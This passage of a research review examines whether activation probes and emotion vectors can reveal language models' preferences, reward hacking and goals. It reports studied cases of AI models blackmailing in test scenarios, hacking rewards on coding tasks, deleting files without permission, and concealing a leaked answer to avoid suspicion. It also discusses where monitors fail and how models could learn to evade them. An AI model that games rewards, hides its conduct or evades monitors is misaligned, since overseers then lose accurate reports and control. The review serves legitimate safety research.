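These personas all came from prompts. Gilg and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be sadistic, and found essentially no transfer between it and the default assistant in either direction. The fine-tuned case may matter more for safety, because a model whose preferences changed during training would not come with a prompt revealing the change.

Increasing the number of personas in the probe's training data from one to three raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.67, with the total fixed at 2,000 tasks. But developers can only include personas they have thought of.

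### Changing a choice by steering

The first report also tested whether the direction affects choices. The researcher steered the model as it ran, adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at the tokens describing one task and subtracting it at those describing the other. In 300 pairs where Gemma chose each task at least a fifth of the time, this shifted the chance of choosing a given task by about 17%. A random direction had almost no effect. Some of these pairs may not have been close calls, because a model that always takes the first task would also choose each task about half the time when the two orders are pooled.

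Gilg and colleagues got a much larger effect by steering at an earlier layer and up to twice as strongly. The chance that Gemma chose the steered task went from about 1% to about 99%. The effect peaked at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the best layer for reading a preference may differ from the best layer for changing it. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe was more accurate there.

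It's less clear that steering makes a task more attractive to the model, since it might just make the task more prominent. One commenter suggested that the direction could represent whatever the model is about to write about. The researcher replied that the probe was trained on prompts with one task and no choice. That is a fair point about the probe, but it doesn't settle what steering does. Asking Gemma which of two tasks to *skip* would help. Gemma should name the other task if steering makes a task more attractive, and the steered task if steering only makes it more prominent.

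### How the emotion vectors were made

Preference and valence can differ, as when a model writes a condolence letter well. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used emotion words to study valence in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, about a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token. The vector for an emotion is the average for its stories minus the average across all the emotions. Finally, they removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these probably reflect general features of language.

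The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers varied only the amount of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking. In a version where the user claimed to feel great, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg, a life-threatening dose, than at 1,000 mg.

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, to relate the vectors to preference. They summarised the choices as Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with these scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

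Steering had effects consistent with the correlations. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would move the model's chance of choosing an activity from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of a vector's steering effect closely tracked its original correlation (r = 0.85).

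But this relationship between valence and preference depends on the tasks. In tests reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic measured preferences over 3,600 mostly everyday tasks in four models. Preference correlated only weakly with valence (−0.14 to +0.22) and more strongly with arousal, the intensity of an emotion (0.35 to 0.43). The models often preferred tasks that involved hard problems or people in difficult situations, such as a worried owner asking about a dog's blood tests. The 64 activities, by contrast, included whole categories designed to be aversive or unsafe, which makes a link with valence easier to find. The two studies also read the vectors at different tokens, so the task mix may not be the only reason for the difference.

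### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the 171 vectors differ from one another mainly in valence, and that their positions on this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.81. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar axis in two small open models, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. In one of these models, however, the correlation for one of the two sets of stories was strong at layer 16 but close to zero by layer 18. Anyone reading valence from activations would therefore have to choose the layer and the stories carefully.

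A valence axis is not very surprising. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple text model might show one too, because emotion words differ in valence. Wording can account for much of a probe's success. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that its probes perfectly separated prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure at the first layer, before the model had done much processing.

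For monitoring, it matters more whose emotion the vectors represent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, rather than a lasting state of the assistant. While the model reads a user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's situation. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the model replies, they predict the emotional tone of the reply, with a correlation of 0.87. The model uses the same vectors for the assistant's emotions as for those of users and characters in stories.

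This makes a high reading ambiguous. If the "desperate" vector is active, the assistant may be stuck on a task, replying to someone facing eviction, or writing a thriller. The model can still track a character's feelings by attending to earlier tokens, but an observer who reads activations one token at a time would miss this.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) conclude that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words and are not functional emotions. They argue that fear in a person narrows attention and speeds up decisions, whereas these vectors only influence the text. For predicting misbehavior, though, the vectors' effects matter more than whether they count as emotions.

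### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts Claude in a fictional company, where it has incriminating information about a person who is obstructing its goals. According to Goldenberg and Gross's summary, Claude blackmailed this person in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

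The other main test used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In an example described by the news site The Decoder, Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failure, until Claude wrote a shortcut that used a mathematical property shared by all the test cases to pass them without solving the general problem. The rate of such reward hacking ranged from about 5% to about 70%, depending on how strongly the researchers steered with this vector.

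These effects are large but may not be typical of other models. *Gemotions*, an informal replication in Gemma 4 31B, found a blackmail rate of 86% without steering. The rate was 89% with steering toward "desperate" and 82% with steering toward "calm". Both changes are in the same direction as Anthropic's, but if each condition had 100 runs, for example, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

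Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that steering Claude toward "desperate" made it cheat more without any visible sign of desperation in its text. Steering it away from "calm" also increased cheating, but filled the text with capital letters and interruptions. Someone who read only the text would have noticed the second kind of cheating much more easily, which is a good reason to monitor the activations.

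### Destructive actions with positive valence

Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows why an alarm triggered by rising negative valence could fail. The company collected internal coding sessions in which the model had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there, with and without steering.

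Adding positive vectors such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while adding negative ones, such as frustration and paranoia, made them less likely. Without steering, positive vectors were also more active, and negative ones less active, before a destructive action than in similar sessions in which the model stopped to think. An alarm based on negative valence would therefore have given an unusually low reading before these actions.

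Anthropic's explanation is that positive valence pushes the model to act at once, while negative valence makes it stop and consider the risks. This fits the steering results, in which the negative vectors also made the model deliberate more often. It partly answers Goldenberg and Gross, because deciding to stop and think changes the model's processing as well as its wording.

An experiment by Han and colleagues, which Williams reviews, supports the same conclusion. They trained a small model to find rewarded squares and avoid penalised ones in a text maze, then extracted a direction in its activations running from bad outcomes to good ones. Steering towards the bad end made the model backtrack and refuse more often and report less confidence in its answers. The direction was only slightly aligned with the valence axis of the emotion vectors (a cosine of 0.12, where 1 means identical), so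 two readouts that both seem to indicate that things are going badly may measure mostly different properties.

Peiris argues that the vectors may track situations that people usually describe in emotional language, such as having few options left or a clear path ahead, rather than emotions themselves. As evidence, she cites a session in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect final proof.

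This account can explain both sets of results, since a model that is stuck may cheat and a model with a clear path may rush ahead. It is also very flexible, because almost any behavior can be attributed to some situation. The emotional account can also explain the results if different negative emotions have different effects, as they do in people. On either account, valence alone is a poor predictor of misbehavior. Desperation increased cheating and paranoia reduced destructive actions, though both are negative. Williams adds that Sofroniew and colleagues steered with individual emotions and never along the valence axis, so their results don't show what valence does on its own.

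### What a valence alarm would catch

Monitoring the "desperate" signal might still give early warning of reward hacking. In the failed proof, the signal fell once the model had committed to its shortcut, so an observer would need to look for a rise followed by a fall. A fall alone is ambiguous, because the signal should also fall when the model finds an honest solution.

False alarms would also be common. In another session, a broken tool returned no output, and the "desperate" signal rose over 847 attempts as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds before drafting an apology. Anthropic's monitors, which judged the model's text rather than its activations, found negative emotion in 1 to 2% of deployed sessions, almost always because a task was failing. If an alarm flagged 150 of 10,000 sessions, including all ten that contained reward hacking, 140 of the 150 alerts would be false.

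Those alerts would be useful for finding broken tasks, and Anthropic has used signs of negative emotion during training this way. To detect misbehavior, a developer would have to choose vectors separately for each kind of misbehavior and test them on real examples. A second alarm for positive valence would not be a good solution, because the model also shows positive emotion when it successfully helps someone.

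Some misbehavior may not register on the emotion vectors. In one session, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found that features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, but it did not report emotion vector readings for this session. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in this session and in a similar case of concealment. If they stay flat while the other features are active, an alarm based on them would miss deliberate concealment.

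## Predicted grader approval and reward hacking

Researchers can tell whether a model is predicting a correct answer or a high score when the grader is flawed, but not when it is accurate. A model that hacks its reward earns a high proxy reward (the score used in training) while failing the intended task, so its expected reward should be high and its estimate of correctness low.

To detect reward hacking from activations, an observer would need to read both the model's prediction of grader approval and its estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's activations imply a 90% chance of approval for each of two programs, but a 90% chance of being correct for the first and only 10% for the second. Only the gap between approval and correctness identifies the second program as a hack. This works only if the model represents both quantities. A model might instead come across a trick that earns reward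 and repeat it because training reinforces it, without ever representing the difference between passing and being correct.

### Training on a test suite with holes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for this difference in open models that they trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems. Most of their results come from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite. A program could cheat this suite by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests had finished, or adding a configuration file that changes how the test software behaves. A complete test suite, not used in training, measured the intended reward. The model saw only the problem, not the tests or their weaknesses.

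| Type of solution | Score on the flawed tests | Score on the complete tests |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 |
| Partly honest | At least 0.8 | Between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Hack | At least 0.8 | Below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | Below 0.8 | Any |

During training, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. On the complete tests, the pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while hacks rose to about 65% of solutions. The researchers put the start of sustained hacking at about step 164, the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least a quarter of the solutions were hacks.

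The researchers used both questions and activations to measure what the model had learned. The two are easy to confuse because the paper calls the questions "direct probes". For the questions, the researchers showed the model a problem with a fixed solution and asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass despite failing the task. Two other language models then scored each answer from 0 to 5.

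The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. For each of correctness, grader acceptance and exploit reasoning, they computed a direction by averaging the hidden states that preceded answers scoring 4 or 5 and subtracting the average of those that preceded answers scoring 0 or 1. They computed these directions at step 200 and applied them unchanged to earlier checkpoints.

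| Direction | Onset in answers | Onset in activations | Held-out AUROC | AUROC on a held-out type of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Step 27 | Step 22 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Grader acceptance | Step 47 | Step 43 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 103 | Step 96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The AUROC stayed near chance with shuffled labels. The order of onset suggests that the model learned to assess correctness, then to predict the grader's approval, and then to identify where the two differ, all before it hacked often.

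However, the activations could not have been used to warn of hacking at step 22 or even step 96, because the researchers needed a checkpoint that was already hacking to find the directions. The lead over hacking also depends on the thresholds, since answer scores and hacking rates are on different scales. Individual hacks also appeared much earlier than step 164. In one published example, the model returned the always-equal object at step 40, apparently believing that this solved the problem, so exploit reasoning came before frequent hacking but not before the first hacks.

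### What the three directions measure

The main weakness of the activation results is their labels, which come from the model's own answers. The scoring guide gives high scores to clear, specific answers, whatever their verdict. For correctness, an answer scores 5 if it assesses the solution clearly and gives a concrete reason. The judges don't see any test results, so a confident mistake can score as high as an accurate assessment. Likewise, a detailed prediction that the grader will reject a solution scores as high as a detailed prediction of acceptance.

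The AUROC of 0.90 therefore means that activations predict how specifically the model will discuss the grader, not that they reveal whether it expects approval. The difference between a new program's readings on the correctness and acceptance directions would not identify a hack, because neither direction runs from "no" to "yes".

The model's correctness score rose long before its written reasoning became accurate about hacks. The score had passed the threshold by about step 27, but at step 40 the reasoning still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the solution was wrong.

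The direction for exploit reasoning comes closer to capturing the gap, since a high score requires a specific way for a failing solution to pass. But the question asks for such a way and mentions a limited grader. A model that can answer this question well might still not think about the grader when writing a program. Beigi and colleagues had good reason to use fixed solutions, because otherwise the directions might have detected only the exploit the model had just written. The drawback is that the prompt raises the subject whose representation they want to measure.

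Test results would make better labels. A researcher could fit one probe to the results of the flawed tests and another to the results of the complete tests, then compare the two probes on hacks. Beigi and colleagues already had both sets of results for every solution in their fixed set, so this experiment would be easy to add. It would also need a text-only baseline, since an always-equal object is easy to recognise in the code.

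The ablation experiment is better evidence that the directions matter outside the questions. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels. Coding accuracy with no evaluator involved fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction for coding success instead lowered it to 0.44, so the effect on hacking was not just general damage to the model.

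But the model did not replace its hacks with honest solutions. Partly honest solutions also became rarer, and ordinary failures became more common. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions contribute to behavior that depends on the grader, and they don't present the ablation as a clean fix. Their caution seems right, because a model that had lost some of its skill at getting programs past tests would show the same pattern, whether or not it had ever predicted approval.

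### Knowing a trick and using it

To separate a model's knowledge of how to cheat from its actual cheating, Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when 40% of its solutions were hacks, and continued training the copies with different rewards. They also tracked the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the model's answers to all three questions scored at least 4. I will call this share the elicited score, and it started at 0.74.

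With the intended reward, hacking fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while the elicited score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed reward. Hacking rose above 0.25 again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. These results come from asking the model questions, and the paper gives no activation readings for this experiment.

The elicited score therefore measures what the model can explain rather than what it is doing. An alarm based on the score would have kept sounding for a model that hacked only 3% of the time. A comparison between two models also supports this. An instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model ended training with a higher elicited score than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.82 against 0.78) but hacked less often (48% against 65%).

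Retained knowledge is the obvious explanation for the quick return of hacking, but the few remaining hacks could also have sped up relearning by themselves. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen hacks that the model tries. If 3% of solutions are hacks, a group of 16 answers to one prompt contains at least one hack about 39% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%.

Beigi and colleagues also trained another copy of the model on random rewards. Its elicited score fell towards 0.15, while 4 to 7% of its solutions still looked like hacks. Restoring the flawed reward for this copy could test whether knowledge or leftover hacks drive the relapse. Hacking should return slowly if knowledge drives it and quickly if leftover hacks do.

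The questions were more useful for forecasting. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 37% if the elicited score was high and 5% if it was low. When the researchers blocked two of the three exploits, the model's answers about the remaining one improved 12 to 17 steps before the model switched to exploiting it. The elicited score also accounted for 77% of the variation between checkpoints in how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This is weaker evidence, because both measures rise during training and would correlate anyway.

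### Monitors that recognise hacking

Other researchers train monitors to detect hacking itself. Such a monitor could catch a hack in progress, but even a perfect one wouldn't show that the model expected approval.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned small Falcon, Llama and Qwen models. They trained one version of each on ordinary instructions and another on answers that exploit a scoring rule. They then trained a monitor to tell which version had produced a text, and tested it on versions trained on mixtures with 5 to 90% hacking data. The monitor reads sparse autoencoder features at every token and averages its readings over the answer or the reasoning.

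The monitor's F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across the mixtures. F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of hacks caught. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were, because if 80% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

The labels are a bigger problem, because they record which version of the model wrote a text, not whether the text is a hack. A monitor that recognised only the style of the hacking dataset would also do well, and its readings would also rise with the share of hacking data, as the readings did here. During written reasoning, the signal was strongest early in Llama and towards the end in Qwen, so an alarm tuned to one model could miss hacks in another.

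Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, labeled behavior instead. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they prompted to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". The model could edit the tests in some tasks but could only write the program in others. A language model judged most of the attempts, and a rule labeled the rest as honest.

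The judge marked every attempt to cheat, including those that failed. On the tasks with editable tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts, and most of them ranked attempts below honest work. Monitors trained on attempts scored 0.96 or higher. A readout of predicted approval would probably also miss attempts that the model expects to fail, since predicted approval should be low for them.

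On new problems, the best monitor using only activations recorded during writing had an AUROC of 0.987. The researchers calculated this within each problem, so the monitor could not succeed by learning which problems tend to lead to cheating. But 22 simple features of the finished program and tests reached 0.985 without activations. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts, with false alarms on 1% of honest attempts. The activations clearly add information, though most of the information was also visible in the files. Their main advantage is speed, since the activation monitor already scored 0.949 three quarters of the way through the final turn.

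### Preparing a monitor before the model hacks

Ideally, a developer would have a monitor ready before a model starts to hack. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to build one with a method they call representational effective theory. A small network compresses the model's hidden states up to the current token into 128 numbers and learns to predict how these numbers will change at the next token. The network also learns to use one of the numbers to indicate hacking.

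Another language model wrote the training examples, which were 1,035 solutions with reasoning. About half used an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter never mentioned one. The researchers fed these texts to GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked (5 of 1,995 responses), and trained the monitor on its hidden states. They then applied the monitor unchanged to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

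The monitor separated hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 others. This is the strongest evidence here that a monitor can recognise hacking a model learns later. Steering the model with the monitor also reduced detected hacks from 37.5% to zero on 64 problems. It kept all 12 honest solutions that had passed the tests, but more responses ended without an answer.

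The test was easier than it appears from these numbers. The prompt described and forbade all three exploits, so the model's reasoning often named the exploit it was about to use. The researchers labeled whole responses by matching fixed text patterns in the final answer, so a simple text search would have scored perfectly. The token test also left out passages in which the model only considered hacking, which are probably the hardest to classify. The researchers had read some of the later model's responses before they wrote the instructions for the training texts. The results cover one small update and one random seed.

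A false alarm rate of 5% on honest responses would also be a problem while hacking is still rare. If 25 of 10,000 responses were hacks, as in the original model, the monitor would catch them but raise about 500 false alarms. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because a model that rarely hacks may also mention hacking less. In about half of the 14 false alarms, the monitor flagged text in which the model rejected, abandoned or denied using an exploit.

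Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, offer a possible explanation for this confusion. They studied 103 long coding sessions in which a Qwen model could pass the tests only by cheating. They computed one direction for passages where it hacked and another for passages where it declined to. The two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of passage tend to occur when the model is about to finish its task.

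A monitor that compares hacking with all other text may therefore partly detect that a decision is near, just as a neuron that responds to both food and shock detects salience. Meek and colleagues subtracted one direction from the other to remove the shared part. Steering with directions from these coding sessions also reduced hacking in tasks outside programming.

### From prompted hacks to learned ones

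Prompting a model to hack is the easiest way to get examples, but developers need to catch hacks that a model learns in training. When a prompt allows cheating, the activations also reflect that permission, and a monitor could come to rely on it. A model may use a learned hack without such permission, and may even treat it as a legitimate solution, as the Qwen model seemed to do at step 40.

Jiang and colleagues checked part of this by removing the permission from their prompts. When the model couldn't edit the tests, it took only 37 shortcuts in 4,000 attempts, and the activation monitor caught 27 of them with about four false alarms. When it could edit the tests, it still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts, and the monitor caught 82% of these with false alarms on 3% of honest attempts. The monitor evidently doesn't depend on the permission, but the model hadn't learned these shortcuts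 through reinforcement learning.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, report a much worse result for hacks that emerged in training. A small Qwen model learned to write short biographies for a reward that gave extra weight to the number of facts, and it began to invent facts. A probe trained on related examples from other sources caught 68% of the positive cases in its own training dataset, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. Since the probe's training examples were not prompted hacks in the same task, the drop may reflect the change of task as much as the change from prompted to learned behavior.

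The activations did contain a usable signal. Wong and colleagues trained probes on hacks from earlier training runs in the same environment. On held-out examples, the probes' AUROC was 0.98 for rewriting tests, 0.91 for agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses and 0.92 for inventing facts, though the last figure comes from only 93 examples. Such probes are much easier to build after the hacking has happened. Using any monitor's score as part of the reward also risks teaching the model to evade that monitor.

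Ustaomeroglu and Qu's result probably differs in large part because their synthetic training texts showed the same three exploits that the later model used. Jiang and colleagues found that monitors performed worse when the training examples matched the hacks less closely. Monitors that had not seen test tampering in training detected it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, the version they had selected as best scored 0.634, while another that had looked slightly worse scored 0.917, so a developer could not have known from the original tests which one to trust.

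Detectors also transfer unevenly between broader kinds of reward hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), an earlier paper from Beigi's group, trained detectors on three kinds. Detectors for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for needlessly long answers worked fairly well on each other's cases, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. Yet training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, so hacking can spread to tasks where a detector trained on code does little better than guessing.

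## What a value readout can and cannot say about goals

Monitors for reward hacking worked best when their training examples resembled the hacks that came later. A developer who worries that a model has learned the wrong goal may have no such examples, because nobody may have thought of that goal. Reading the model's values seems to offer a way round this. The argument has three premises:

1. A misaligned system rates some outcomes higher than its developers would.
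2. Its activations represent that rating.
3. A probe can find the representation.

If all three premises hold, developers could read off what the system rates highly and compare it with what they intended. Each premise is plausible for some systems and doubtful for others. Even together, the premises don't fully support the conclusion, because two systems with different goals can have the same value estimates.

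### Bad behavior without a bad rating

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a system as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. A system that plans towards the wrong goal in this sense rates outcomes differently than its developers do. But a system can also do harm through incompetence or a false belief, like the coding model that seemed to think its always-equal object solved the problem, or through learned responses that involve no comparison of outcomes.

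Langosco and colleagues tested a way of telling these cases apart in a small grid world. They calculated how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some square, and how likely if it were following an arbitrary rule. One agent went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. For another agent, which moved randomly once its starting point had changed, that probability was about 7%. But the method needs a list of every goal the agent might have. In a grid the list is just the squares, but they acknowledge that useful lists are hard to write for more complex environments.

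Language models are harder to classify. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on mazes drawn in text, where it had to reach a goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key, although 97% of its moves overall were the best available. The model may have been slightly drawn to keys for their own sake, or it may have assumed that a key in a maze is there for a reason, and its moves alone don't show which.

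### Where a rating might be stored

Some agents have a separate component for rating situations. PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an example, has one learned model that predicts what will happen next and another that predicts reward. It simulates many sequences of actions and favors those with the highest predicted reward. Because the reward model is separate, an observer can run it on any situation the agent can represent without having to search for it first.

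A language model is a single network, and Ngo and colleagues say that how far such networks plan towards their own goals is an important open question. A good actor can in principle discard all information about value. CoinRun's actor did not go where its critic's estimate was highest, and animals can approach and avoid things without any shared signal for good and bad. The second premise therefore needs to be checked for each system.

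Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B that recovered a rough map of the maze from its activations, including the positions of the model and the goal. The probes also recovered several of the model's planned moves. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations encoded less of the map and more about the next move. These results are encouraging for reading plans. But the prompt had told the model where to go, so the map mainly shows that the model understood its assignment. A model with a different destination in mind would also need that understanding to appear obedient.

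### Four squares and a coin

Suppose a probe reads an agent's values perfectly. The agent stands in a row of four squares with a coin on the last one. Entering that square earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, and the discount factor is 0.9. Square three is worth 1, because the reward is one step away. Square two is worth 0.9 and square one 0.81.

An agent that wants the coin at the end of the row has exactly the same values as one that wants to reach the end whether or not the coin is there, so even a better probe could not distinguish them. Their values would differ only if someone moved the coin, for example to square two.

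| Agent's position | Value to a coin-seeker | Value to an end-seeker | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square one | 1 | 0.81 | Both step right |
| Square three | 1 | 1 | Coin-seeker steps left, end-seeker steps right |

Both agents step right from square one, so only their values distinguish them there. On square three, each agent is one step from its goal, so the values match and only the behavior differs. A value readout can therefore add to what an observer learns from behavior, provided the observer moves the coin.

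Value counts everything a situation leads to, so it doesn't separate what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it needs along the way. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This would have been easy to miss during training, when a high value next to a key would have looked correct.

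*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the theory behind moving the coin. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. Some ambiguity about the reward is permanent, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Observing the agent in new environments can remove the rest, and Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads needs only a few. Their proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, and nobody has that much control over the situations a deployed language model meets.

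Developers can also vary the training environment so that the agent learns the right goal, but it is hard to know how much variation is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the CoinRun experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to collect them wherever they were. In a maze game where Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese, the agent kept using location as a shortcut until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

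### Different values, same behavior

The reverse problem is that two agents can have very different values and behave identically. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn. Let Φ (phi) be any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the game is over. The new reward for moving from s to s′ is

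R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path that starts at s₀ and continues to s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, which its later choices can't affect. Every value at a state s therefore changes by −Φ(s), and the best policy stays the same.

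In the row of squares, a suitable Φ can turn the values upside down.

| Square | Original value | Φ | New value | New reward for stepping right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | −2.19 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Two | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Value now falls as the agent approaches the end, but heading for the end is still the best policy. Stepping back from square two to square one incurs a penalty of 0.87, so the agent can't gain by moving back and forth. Someone who assumed that agents move towards high values would conclude that this one wanted to stay on square one.

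Watching the agents learn would not necessarily reveal which rewards they receive. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ with one that receives none but starts with Φ added to its value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout, and they behave indistinguishably under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

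Comparing values within a single situation is safer, because shaping changes the value of every available action by the same amount. On square two, stepping right is worth 0.171 more than stepping left under either reward. A probe that compares two of the model's options at one moment therefore avoids a problem that affects any comparison between different moments.

### What an exact readout would add

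*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data of a given kind.

| What the observer knows exactly | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| The value of every action in every state | How an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
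| How often a noisy agent chooses each action, with better actions chosen more often | The same, plus any shaping |
| Which actions are best in every state | The same, plus any other change that leaves those actions best |

The best theoretical argument for looking inside a system is that an observer can detect shaping from exact action values but not from behavior. In the shaped row, an observer who reads 3 on square one and 2 on square two can calculate that the step between them earns 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. This calculation needs accurate amounts, which real probes are far from providing, and researchers mostly judge probes by how well they rank cases.

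Even exact values don't determine the rewards behind them, which can matter if an action's consequences later change. Suppose that pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each room give the button the same value as rewards of 2 for A and 0 for B. If someone rewires the button so that it always leads to B, pressing it is worth 1 under the first set of rewards and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's consequences change, a reward that fitted the old values perfectly can imply any new value for that action. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, which seems natural for most goals people worry about.

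Predictions from behavior alone have limits too. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how accurate such predictions can be in new environments, even if the agent acts on a model of the world.

The inferences from behavior above also assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, we can infer almost nothing about goals from behavior. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any reward fits any behavior if the observer can choose what to assume about how the agent plans. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because reversing both the reward and the planning gives an explanation about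 as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and merely follows its policy.

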